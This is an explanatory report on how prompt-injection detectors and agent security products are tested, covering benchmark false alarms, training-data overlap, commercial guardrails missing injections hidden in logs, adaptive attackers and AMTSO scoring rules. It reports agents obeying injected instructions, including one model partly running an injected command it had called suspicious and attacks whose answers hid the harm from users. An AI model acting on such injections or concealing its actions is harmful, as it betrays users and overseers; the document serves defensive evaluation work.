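The correlation between 15 detectors' false-positive rates on AgentDojo and on τ-bench was 0.67, which means that about 88 of the 105 possible pairs of detectors kept their order, ignoring ties. The rates themselves changed much more than the ranking did. Prismor's rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, and the rate for Meta's older Prompt Guard 1 fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. A buyer can use the published ranking to draw up a shortlist, but still needs to measure false alarms on their own agent's outputs, which takes little effort because it requires no attacks.

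Tests with a working agent also found that these false alarms stop it from completing many ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran AgentDojo's tasks on an agent using the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack present fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The agent lost about four in ten of the tasks it could otherwise do. This is fewer than the six in ten that Liu's counting rule predicts, perhaps because an agent can sometimes finish a task without the output that the detector withheld. *CausalArmor* (2026) likewise reports that trained classifiers often block benign tool outputs on AgentDojo, though the paper proposes a rival defence.

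### Detection rankings that change with the benchmark

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one doesn't help predict its rank on the other. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.28, which means that about 67 of 105 pairs of detectors were in the same order on both, compared with the 52 or 53 expected by chance. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks.

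With only fifteen detectors, a correlation of 0.28 (p = 0.17) cannot distinguish no transfer from moderate transfer. The top rankings were also more consistent than the correlation suggests. Horizon-Labs ranked first on both agent benchmarks, and Wolf Defender ranked second on one and third on the other. The two judges detected between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, which is respectable for models not trained for the task, but each must run a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on every tool output.

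The AgentDojo figures are also less precise than they look. The study's counts imply that its 585 benign outputs are 195 outputs repeated for each of three attack templates, so one or two high-scoring outputs determine the 1% threshold. The judge built on Llama-3.1-8B had a detection rate of 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, and Liu attributes the width to a few such outputs. PIGuard's 2.1% detection rate is imprecise for the same reason. At its default threshold, PIGuard detects 73.1% of these attacks but flags a fifth of the benign outputs.

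False alarms carry over better than detection, plausibly because they depend on what benign outputs look like, and both agent benchmarks return structured records. Detection also depends on how attackers word the instruction and where they place it. AgentDojo's overt instructions resemble the direct prompt injections in Prismor's training data, but a request inside a product name does not.

Detection also varied with the attacker's goal. BIPIA includes instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, and PIGuard was the only approach that caught more than 39% of these. Missing them harms a company less than missing an order to send money, but an average over all attacks counts both misses equally.

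### Why PIGuard led on BIPIA

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which compared nine guardrails. Seven were injection detectors, some tested in several versions. The other two judged whether an agent had called the right function, and neither was reliable. The testers ran the injection detectors on emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark. PIGuard was the only one that did well on both, with F1 scores of 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables. Sentinel scored 0.87 on emails but 0.03 on tables.

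The benign items in that comparison were 11,248 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of requests to chatbots. None were emails or tables, so a detector could score well by flagging anything that looked like either, whether or not it contained an attack.

On the emails, PIGuard flagged roughly a quarter of the benign prompts, although the post called it permissive enough to let them through. It detected 96% of the 11,250 attacks, or 10,800, with a precision of 79%, so it must also have raised about 2,900 false alarms. This is hard to see from the F1 score because half the items were attacks.

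Mozilla.ai presented indirect injection as a task the detectors had not learned, but Liu found 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. These included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half, none of which appeared in the training data, although the same generator produced both halves and their attacks sit in the same kinds of documents. PIGuard's 95.1% therefore measures its performance on unseen attack texts from a benchmark it was partly trained on.

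PIGuard's training data contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When the instructions appeared in τ-bench product names, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine missing from its training data. Nine is a small sample, but there is no sign that having trained on the wording helped once the surrounding text was new. Detection seems to depend on whether the detector has trained on inputs of the same form.

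Horizon-Labs fits this explanation. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no text from the three benchmarks' attacks or from InjecAgent in the five datasets searched. Other detectors fit it less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught 69.4%. Liu could audit only two of the fifteen detectors, and the searches could find exact copies but not paraphrases. Wolf Defender's training data are not public, and its documentation reports an evaluation on a set built from AgentDojo's attacks, so its high score there calls for some caution.

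In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the company Zenity, measured how much familiar data can inflate a score. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and benign texts. The AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset supplied both training and test texts, but fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign texts, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a text came from. A second classifier, trained to name the source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time.

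Developers sometimes disclose such overlap themselves. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its new detector caught 99.9% of the attacks in a test set called PI-RU, and that at least 27.1% of the set overlaps with the detector's training data. A score near 100% gives a buyer reason to ask first how much of the test set overlaps with the training data.

### LLM Guard under different test conditions

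ProtectAI v2 is also the injection scanner in LLM Guard, an open toolkit that screens a model's inputs and outputs. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a May 2026 study from the University of Nottingham, tested it on separate collections of prompts and compared it with classifiers its researchers trained on 694 texts from other datasets. The results below are for a false-positive rate of 5%.

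| Test collection | Attacks detected by LLM Guard | Attacks detected by a word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with ordinary instructions as benign items | 20.6% | 27.8% |
| Injections, with harmless texts full of suspicious words | 0.3% | 54.5% |
| Injections from Qualifire's standard benchmark | 33.3% | 15.5% |

The word-frequency classifier uses only the frequency of words and word pairs. On the second collection, it also had the best balance of errors of all the models in the study, including far larger ones, presumably because the attacks there shared a distinctive vocabulary. On the standard benchmark, LLM Guard detected twice as many attacks as the word-frequency classifier. Which of the two performs better therefore depends on the collection used for the test.

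The harmful requests are a slightly unfair test, since LLM Guard's scanner looks for injections and many harmful requests contain none. That problem does not apply to the second collection, where LLM Guard found 1 of 339 attacks at a 5% false positive rate because its scores did not separate them from harmless sentences that mention ignoring instructions or system prompts. Even on the collection where it did best, it missed two thirds of the attacks. All of these texts were standalone prompts, so the study did not measure how LLM Guard performs on tool outputs, but Liu's results for the same classifier on tool outputs were no better.

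### Commercial guardrails

Liu and the Nottingham study both left out closed commercial detectors, but some independent figures on them exist. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested guardrails from three cloud providers on attacks hidden in the logs that a debugging agent reads after software fails. An outsider can easily get text into these logs, because a program that crashes on a user's input often copies that input into its error log.

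Shah wrote 32 attacks. A few were obvious, with words like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others imitated repair notes, citing an invented procedure number and including a command that would give the attacker more access. The test software sent each tool result to the guardrails and recorded their verdicts without blocking anything, so it measured only detection.

| Guardrail | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
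| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open detector | 1 of 32 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | did not inspect tool results |

The one attack that Azure caught was obvious. Shah reports, without giving counts, that the guardrails detected the same attacks without the surrounding log text. That fits the DKnownAI comparison, in which the AWS and Azure products received texts directly and flagged more than 80% of the harmful ones. The AWS result reflects a gap in coverage, because in a setup like Shah's, Bedrock's filter never receives the content that carries an indirect injection. A buyer could read an accurate detection rate for the filter without realising this.

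The test was small and one person wrote all the attacks, so the results don't give a general detection rate for either Azure or Google. Even if the 32 attacks were a random sample, detecting none of them would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 11%. Shah included only ten benign records, too few to measure false alarms. Shah works at Amazon, which sells one of the products, but did the study independently. The results do show that in April 2026 attacks without any technical disguise could pass two major commercial filters.

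*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares guardrails from Azure, Bedrock and others and concludes that stronger security often makes a system less usable. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail is among the products tested, so the comparison has the same conflict of interest as any vendor benchmark.

### A flagged text and a compromised agent

All these tests count an attack as detected when the detector flags a text that contains it, whether or not the agent would have obeyed. AgentDojo normally scores whether the agent carried out the malicious task. Liu reused its data to test detectors without running an agent, so the detection rates in that study measure only how often the detectors flagged injections.

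This would matter little if detectors found harmful and harmless injections equally well. Suppose a share $s$ of attacks would succeed without the product, and the detector flags a share $d_s$ of those and a share $d_u$ of the unsuccessful ones. Its overall detection rate is

$$D = s\,d_s + (1-s)\,d_u$$

If 40 of 100 attacks would succeed, a detector that flags only half of those 40 but 95% of the other 60 has a detection rate of 77%, even though it misses 20 attacks that would do damage.

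*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, by Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the company Operant AI, reports a gap of this kind. They tested five methods that read signals inside the model while it processes a text, rather than released text detectors. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs for each of two open models. Another model judged whether each response to an attack followed the attacker's instruction, and they scored the methods separately on successful and unsuccessful attacks.

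The table gives AUROC for two of the methods, PIShield and Attention Tracker. PIShield looks for signs of an injection, and Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's instruction.

| Model | Method | All attacks | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
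| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | PIShield | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | Attention Tracker | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Gemma, PIShield's combined score was much higher, so a buyer relying on that score would choose it, but Attention Tracker was better at finding the attacks that worked. On Qwen, the combined scores were almost equal and hid a large difference. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a detector to catch and for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves weaker signs and influences the answer more. They acknowledge that the successful attacks may also have differed in wording or length, so the cause isn't settled.

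Their definition of success is also limited because the models answered in text and called no tools. A "successful" attack produced an answer that complied, but didn't make an agent send mail or run a command. They also adapted the methods to a common format and replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma). PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 may not have the same gap, but a test that pools all attacks can't rule it out.

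A model that recognises an attack may still carry out part of it. In one of Shah's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a log entry as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then issued the rest of the injected command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 runs on Shah's benign records, which even a perfect injection detector would have passed. Some of those records described repairs that somebody had already made.

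A tester can measure the difference by adding a baseline run with the product off and recording both the alarms and the agent's actions. Most studies of released detectors don't include this baseline, because replaying fixed texts takes fewer resources and gives less ambiguous labels. The studies also use fixed attacks, so Liu treats their detection rates as upper bounds on the rates against an attacker who adapts to the detector. They test detectors on one text at a time, so they don't cover products that compare a tool call with the user's request or follow an agent's actions over a whole task.

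## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks tries each one and counts how many fail. A real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and send a version that isn't on any list. The developer of the defence has also usually seen the public lists and may have trained on them. A good score on a fixed list therefore overstates the protection against anyone who can try again.

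A defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail against nearly all attacks tuned to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by a model's own user to get forbidden answers), choosing and tuning a method for each. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the tuned attacks 96%.

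Four of the 12 defences were detectors. The attack success rate was above 90% against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard, which also raised many false alarms in Liu's tests. Nasr and colleagues note that many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag far more legitimate text. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

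### How an adaptive test runs

An adaptive test is a loop. The attacker, a person or a program, writes an injection and puts it somewhere an outsider could put it. The tester runs the agent on a normal task and tells the attacker something about the outcome. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows, what the attacker learns from each failure, how many tries the test allows and when it stops.

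Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. An attack program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that machine-learning researchers often use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the defence, and security specialists for one who refines an attack by querying the target repeatedly. A vendor could therefore truthfully call a test adaptive even if it covered only one of these kinds of attacker.

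The attacker's feedback can range from just "failed" to the detector's confidence score, which Nasr and colleagues gave their attack program. Access to the score is realistic for a released detector, which an attacker can download and query in private, but less realistic for a closed service that returns only a verdict.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's success depends on the number of tries and the attacker's ability. The attack program runs 16 copies of a model that share notes, each with 20 tries, and stops at the first success. In each of 100 scenarios, it tries to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every try failed.

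| Model under attack | 150 tries by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 tries by Gemini 4 Argon | 320 tries by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have got a perfect score in a test that used only the weaker attacker and stopped at 150 tries. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and they switched off the defences that Google runs around the models. The figures therefore measure the models' own resistance, not the protection a Google customer gets. Most of the target calls were also harmless, and a model might refuse a plainly harmful one more often.

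Another drawback of stopping at the first success is that it shows a scenario can be broken, but not whether the same injection would work again.

### CAISI's experiments and the public competition

CAISI (now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against both known hijacking attacks and new ones adapted to the model. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote the new attacks. They developed them on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

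The 81% was measured on held-back tasks, so it can't come from rewording an attack until it worked on one particular case. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, which they weren't written for. CAISI warns against relying on the average alone, since the malicious tasks differ in both success rate and harm. Attempts to get the agent to run a malicious script, which can enable further attacks, often succeeded. Mass theft of files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than sending an innocuous email.

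CAISI later helped analyse a much larger public competition on the platform of the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user.

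Participants could read the conversation up to the point of injection, knew which action they had to cause and saw the agent's response after each try. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The true upper bound is higher, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker would succeed more often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions represent real adversaries better than fixed benchmarks do.

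The competition's 0.5% also counts every draft of an attack, while CAISI's 81% is for its best finished attack. Comparing the two percentages would greatly exaggerate how much models improved between 2024 and 2025.

### What a small success rate per try adds up to

Suppose a product and the model behind it stop 98% of attacks, so that each try succeeds 2% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

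$$1-0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. With 150 tries it would be about 95%. A vendor can accurately advertise that 98% of attacks fail while a patient attacker is more likely than not to get through.

Real tries are not independent, so the true figure can be far lower or higher. It is lower when the targets differ in difficulty, as CAISI's malicious tasks did. If every attack succeeds against 2 of 100 targets and none succeeds against the other 98, the success rate is still 2% after 50 tries. Rewordings of one idea also tend to fail together, because whatever stopped the first version often stops the next.

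The competition gives a rough measure of this. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 each if participants had spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some of the gap arises because participants chose where to focus their effort, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. Even so, a company that saw only the 0.5% rate would not guess that attackers had broken about a third of the scenarios.

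Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can learn from earlier successes. Kurakin and colleagues ran their strongest attacker against Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored techniques, and the model withstood 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. When the attack program could save what had worked in one scenario and reuse it in the next, that share fell to 5%. People in the competition also reused successful attacks, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

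Failed tries can also give an attacker away. If a detector flagged each failed try with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that it would miss all 49 failures would be about 0.6%. A product that misses the successful attack might still have warned the security team several times, so a tester should also record alarms on failed tries. Those warnings only help if somebody picks them out from the false alarms in time. The team gets no such warnings if the attacker practises on a private copy of the product and sends the victim only the finished attack.

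### Many attacks, few techniques

To harden an agent, developers often use an attack program that learns by trial and error to write injections. They keep the injections that work and train the agent's model on them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection gives a stronger defence, using two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and their own, part of a system called PIPETTE. Each program attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers retrained the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from another benchmark. The last column gives the result for the most successful of the three.

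| Attack program | Successful attacks collected | Practice tasks broken | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33% | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 69% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| PIPETTE's program | 8,299 | 71% | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

The number of attacks in a collection doesn't predict how strong the resulting defence will be. PISmith's collection was two thirds larger than RL-Hammer's but produced a weaker defence, while the largest collection produced the strongest.

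He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a technique that works, it repeats that technique across tasks to earn its reward. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so rephrasing an old technique can satisfy them. To test for repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. They then scored how well that set explained unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. PIPETTE's program, which earns an extra reward for techniques it has not used before, reached about 0.60.

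The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. PISmith's collection produced a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons, but in two of those three the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be due to chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages cover only tasks already known to be vulnerable. He and colleagues haven't checked their scoring model against human judgement, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

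A detector can catch most of the attacks in a test and still miss most of the techniques. Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are variants of one technique and 100 are spread over nine others. A detector that recognises only the first technique scores 90% but misses the other nine. An attacker who can try again will soon move to one of those nine. A buyer can check for this gap by asking for the detection rate for each technique instead of the total number of attacks.

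Testers also have to say whether they are counting the techniques they tried or the techniques that worked. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an attack program with a catalogue of 132 techniques and reports that 54 of them appeared in none of the program's successful attacks. The program stops at the first success, so some of the 54 may be absent only because they came too late in the order.

### Stronger defences and weaker attackers

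Developers of some later defences report that their systems withstand adaptive attacks. After He and colleagues hardened three models with the full PIPETTE system, search programs with about 250 tries per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. Before hardening, the rate on one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, was as high as 92.5%. *CoER* (2026) reports 8 successes in 3,561 adaptive attack tests, though these came from running the same 1,187 cases three times. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack program tried to extract planted secrets from nine configurations. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But checking an answer for a known secret is much easier than recognising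 a harmful tool call.

These results can't simply replace the earlier ones, because a weak attacker can make a defence look strong. He and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign, against which 96% of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded. They used the same kind of search, with a small model writing the attacks, against a small version of the defended model. The attacks succeeded in 12.5% of tasks with the defence and in only 17.5% without it, so there was little for any defence to prevent. The baseline run in an adaptive test therefore has to use the same attacker and the same number of tries as the run with the defence.

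### Cost, repeatability and fairness

Vendors can reasonably object that adaptive tests are expensive, hard to repeat and unfair between products. The tests are expensive because one attack method can require 10,000 agent runs against a single defence (250 tries on each of 40 tasks), which is also why the samples are so small. Even if no attack succeeds on 40 tasks, the true success rate could be as high as about 9%.

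Testers often cannot repeat somebody else's test. Kurakin and colleagues found that most developers of adaptive attacks, fearing misuse, share neither the code nor the attacking model. The one open attack program they could run succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences on. Their own program succeeded in 6 with 25 tries.

The complaint about fairness also has support. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defences, since the benchmarks and attacks differed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a ranking of attacks that reversed when the test rules changed. Under the original rules, one attack method succeeded 32% of the time and another 64%. After the researchers changed how many responses and parallel attempts each method got, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. A ranking of products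 could change in the same way if one product faced more tries than another.

A fixed attack budget and a published attacker profile partly address all three complaints. The budget caps the cost and gives the attacker the same number of tries against every product. The profile states which model or people carry out the attacks, what they know about the product, what feedback they get and when they stop, so another tester can set up a similar test without seeing the attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also states what each possible outcome would mean. Testers can publish results at several budgets, as Kurakin and colleagues did, so that a buyer who expects a persistent attacker can find the relevant figure.

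Equal budgets don't make the tests equally hard, because an attack method may suit one product better than another. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reduces this problem by using six methods and reporting the highest success rate for each defence. People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues gave a subset of cases to both the search program and human participants. The program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. Skilled people are therefore better for finding out whether a product can be broken at all, though a program with a fixed budget is better for comparing products.

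The profile also goes out of date. Gray Swan has run new rounds of its competition, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists up to August 2026, and has added a bug bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, no attack by three earlier Gemini models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, but attacks by Argon itself succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios. Testers need to report the date and the attacking model with each adaptive result, and to repeat the test when a stronger attacker becomes available.

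## How test laboratories build and score a test

A buyer may have to choose between a filter that scans incoming mail and a program that checks tool calls, so a useful test has to be fair to both. AMTSO, the association of vendors and testers, has published guidelines for testing security software since 2008, and in June 2026 it drafted a set for agent security products. The working group included staff from vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure and from laboratories such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. AMTSO invited public comments until 20 July and adopted a version in September (AMTSO, 2026), so some of the June rules may have changed.

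The draft's first principle is to score products by the result for the user, regardless of their design. If the mail filter and the tool-call checker both keep the inbox's contents from leaving the company, they should get the same score, even though the checker let the malicious email reach the model. Most of the other rules help the tester establish what happened and whether the product caused it.

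### Choosing the scenarios

AMTSO sorts attacks into five vectors and ranks them by importance, so that a laboratory with limited time can test the highest-ranked first.

| Vector | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct input | Somebody with a stolen account asks the agent to list its tools, then to ignore a policy |
| Indirect content | A web page or email contains hidden instructions |
| Tools and extensions | A tool's description changes after the company has approved the tool |
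| Outbound actions | The agent sends database records to an outside address |
| Memory and other agents | An instruction saved in the agent's memory takes effect during a later task |

The tools category includes servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The categories overlap because "outbound actions" describes where the harm occurs, while the others mostly describe how the attack reaches the agent. A poisoned email that makes an assistant forward the inbox belongs in both "indirect content" and "outbound actions". A laboratory that reports results by category has to choose one of them to avoid counting the attack twice.

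A well-built scenario specifies the user's legitimate request, the malicious instruction, the available tools, the harmful outcome and the points where the product could intervene. In a test of a mail assistant, for example, the user asks for a summary, and an email in the inbox contains an instruction to forward account details to the attacker. The laboratory plants an invented account number in the inbox and uses an address on a server it controls as the attacker's address. If the number reaches that server, the attack has worked, regardless of what the product logged.

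AMTSO wants testers to use only synthetic or approved data and to keep attacks away from outside systems. These precautions are sensible, but they make some attacks harder to reproduce. EchoLeak, for example, got data out of Microsoft's assistant through a Microsoft service that the security rules permitted. A laboratory that hosts every service itself has to build a stand-in for that one, and a product that recognises the real service might treat the stand-in differently. AMTSO therefore asks laboratories to report which parts of the environment were real and which were simulated.

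The scenarios also have to match what the vendor claims. A product that doesn't process images shouldn't lose marks for missing an instruction hidden in a screenshot. But percentages from different sets of scenarios aren't comparable. A product with narrow claims could score 95% on a few scenarios, while a broader product scores 80% on a much harder set. Buyers therefore need to know which scenarios the laboratory left out for each product.

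Laboratories may accept scenarios from vendors, but AMTSO warns against giving any one vendor's contributions too much weight and against a collection that suits one model or product design. The draft does not require an adaptive attacker, so a laboratory could comply with it using a fixed list of attacks.

### Checking that the attacks work

Antivirus testers have long dealt with dead samples, which are malicious files that no longer do anything, and agent attacks can stop working too. The server that should receive the stolen data may be down, a malicious tool may no longer connect, or the provider may have updated the model so that it ignores the instruction. Under AMTSO's rules, a scenario is normally valid only if the harm can occur in the same environment with the product absent, disabled or set not to intervene. A scenario that fails this check cannot count as a missed detection, though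 the tester may keep it as a harmless control. If only the attacker's server has disappeared, the tester can replace it with a safe imitation and keep the scenario.

AMTSO considers this baseline validation stronger when the tester does it both before and after the main test. Suppose 88 scenarios work on Monday with the product off. The tester then switches the product on for the main test, and when the tester switches it off again on Friday, only 80 scenarios work. Something other than the product disabled the other eight. If those eight also failed while the product was on, the tester can't tell whether the product stopped them. Without Friday's check, the tester could have counted all eight as successes for the product.

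The baseline also covers ordinary tasks, because the product isn't to blame for a summary that fails without it.

Agents carry state over from one task to the next, so the tester has to reset them between independent scenarios. The reset normally covers the conversation, short-term memory, files, the test database and the tool servers. The tester also has to clear approvals. If a simulated user allowed the assistant to send external email in one scenario, the agent software may send the next attack's message without requesting approval.

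Some attacks work only because the system keeps information from an earlier stage. A tool might be harmless when a company approves it, then change its description a week later to ask for passwords. A product can detect the change by comparing the two descriptions, but only if it has kept the old one. If the tester wipes the product's records between the two stages, AMTSO requires the report to state that the scenario did not test the product's ability to detect the change. For attacks stored in the agent's memory, the tester has to confirm both that the instruction was saved and that it later took effect.

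Even after a full reset, the same attack on the same agent can end differently, because models choose their words partly at random. AMTSO asks testers to repeat runs where this matters and to publish the spread of outcomes, but leaves the number of repeats to the laboratory. A product that stops a given attack 90% of the time has about a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of stopping it in all of three runs, so a perfect record over three runs doesn't show that the product is reliable.

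Repeating attacks can't make up for a small set of scenarios. If a laboratory runs 50 attacks ten times each, it gets 500 results but has still tried only 50 attacks. The repeats measure how consistently the product handles those 50, not how it would handle a different attack.

### Deciding what counts as a success

AMTSO's draft gives each run one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | Credit to the product |
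|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stopped or materially disrupted the harm | Prevention |
| Detected but not prevented | The product identified the attack, but the harm occurred | Detection only |
| Model refusal | The model declined by itself | None |
| Model recognition | The model remarked on something suspicious, but the harm was not blocked | None |
| Missed | The harm occurred and the product neither detected nor prevented it | None |
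| Inconclusive | The tester cannot establish what happened | None |

A tester who reads only the agent's answer can easily mistake the model's recognition of an attack for a successful defense. In Shah's test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed most of the instructions in a log entry that it had called suspicious. AMTSO therefore prefers records of tool calls, network traffic and the state of the test environment to the vendor's statements. These records also help when a product reports only a daily total of detections, because they at least show whether each attack reached its goal.

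A product gets credit for a model's refusal only if the tester can show that the product caused it. Some products could, for instance, add a warning to the text the model reads, which leads the model to refuse. To show that the warning caused the refusal, the tester has to compare how often the model refuses with the product on and off over several runs.

Two of the outcomes still require judgement. The draft doesn't define "materially disrupted", so laboratories could disagree about a product that removes nine of ten customer records from an outgoing message. They could also disagree about approval prompts, which AMTSO accepts as a form of prevention although they only stop an attack if the user says no. A product that asked for approval before every action would prevent every attack in a test where the simulated user always declined, but real users who see such prompts all day will probably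 approve many without reading them. AMTSO asks laboratories to report approval prompts separately from automatic blocking and to describe whether the prompt gives a reasonable user enough information to decide.

### Scoring 100 scenarios

Suppose a laboratory prepares 100 attack scenarios. In 12 of them, the harm never occurs with the product off, because a tool doesn't load or the attacker's server is unreachable. The other 88 work at least some of the time. With the product on, those 88 turn out as follows:

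| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The model refuses | 30 |
| The product prevents the harm | 40 |
| The product detects the attack without stopping it | 8 |
| The product misses the attack | 10 |

Only ten attacks went through unnoticed, so a careless or generous tester would report that the product "handled" 90% of attacks. That figure includes 12 attacks that could not have worked, 30 that the model refused, and eight that did their damage even though the product raised an alarm. The table shows how much the result depends on what is counted.

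| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Handled" | (12 + 30 + 40 + 8) / 100 | 90% |
| Harm avoided, by model or product | (30 + 40) / 88 | 80% |
| Prevented by the product, all valid scenarios | 40 / 88 | 45% |
| Prevented by the product, refusals excluded | 40 / 58 | 69% |
| Detected or prevented, refusals excluded | (40 + 8) / 58 | 83% |

The 80% measures the safety of this model and this product together, which is what a company using both will experience, but it would change with another model. The 45% understates the product's contribution, because the product had nothing to stop in the 30 scenarios that the model refused. Among the 58 attacks that the model did not refuse, the product prevented 69% and detected or prevented 83%. Those two figures describe its contribution best, and a laboratory should publish both, because the difference between them is the eight attacks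 that succeeded even though the product raised an alarm.

If the 58 attacks were a random sample of the attacks a company might face, the 95% interval around the 69% figure would run from about 56% to 79%.

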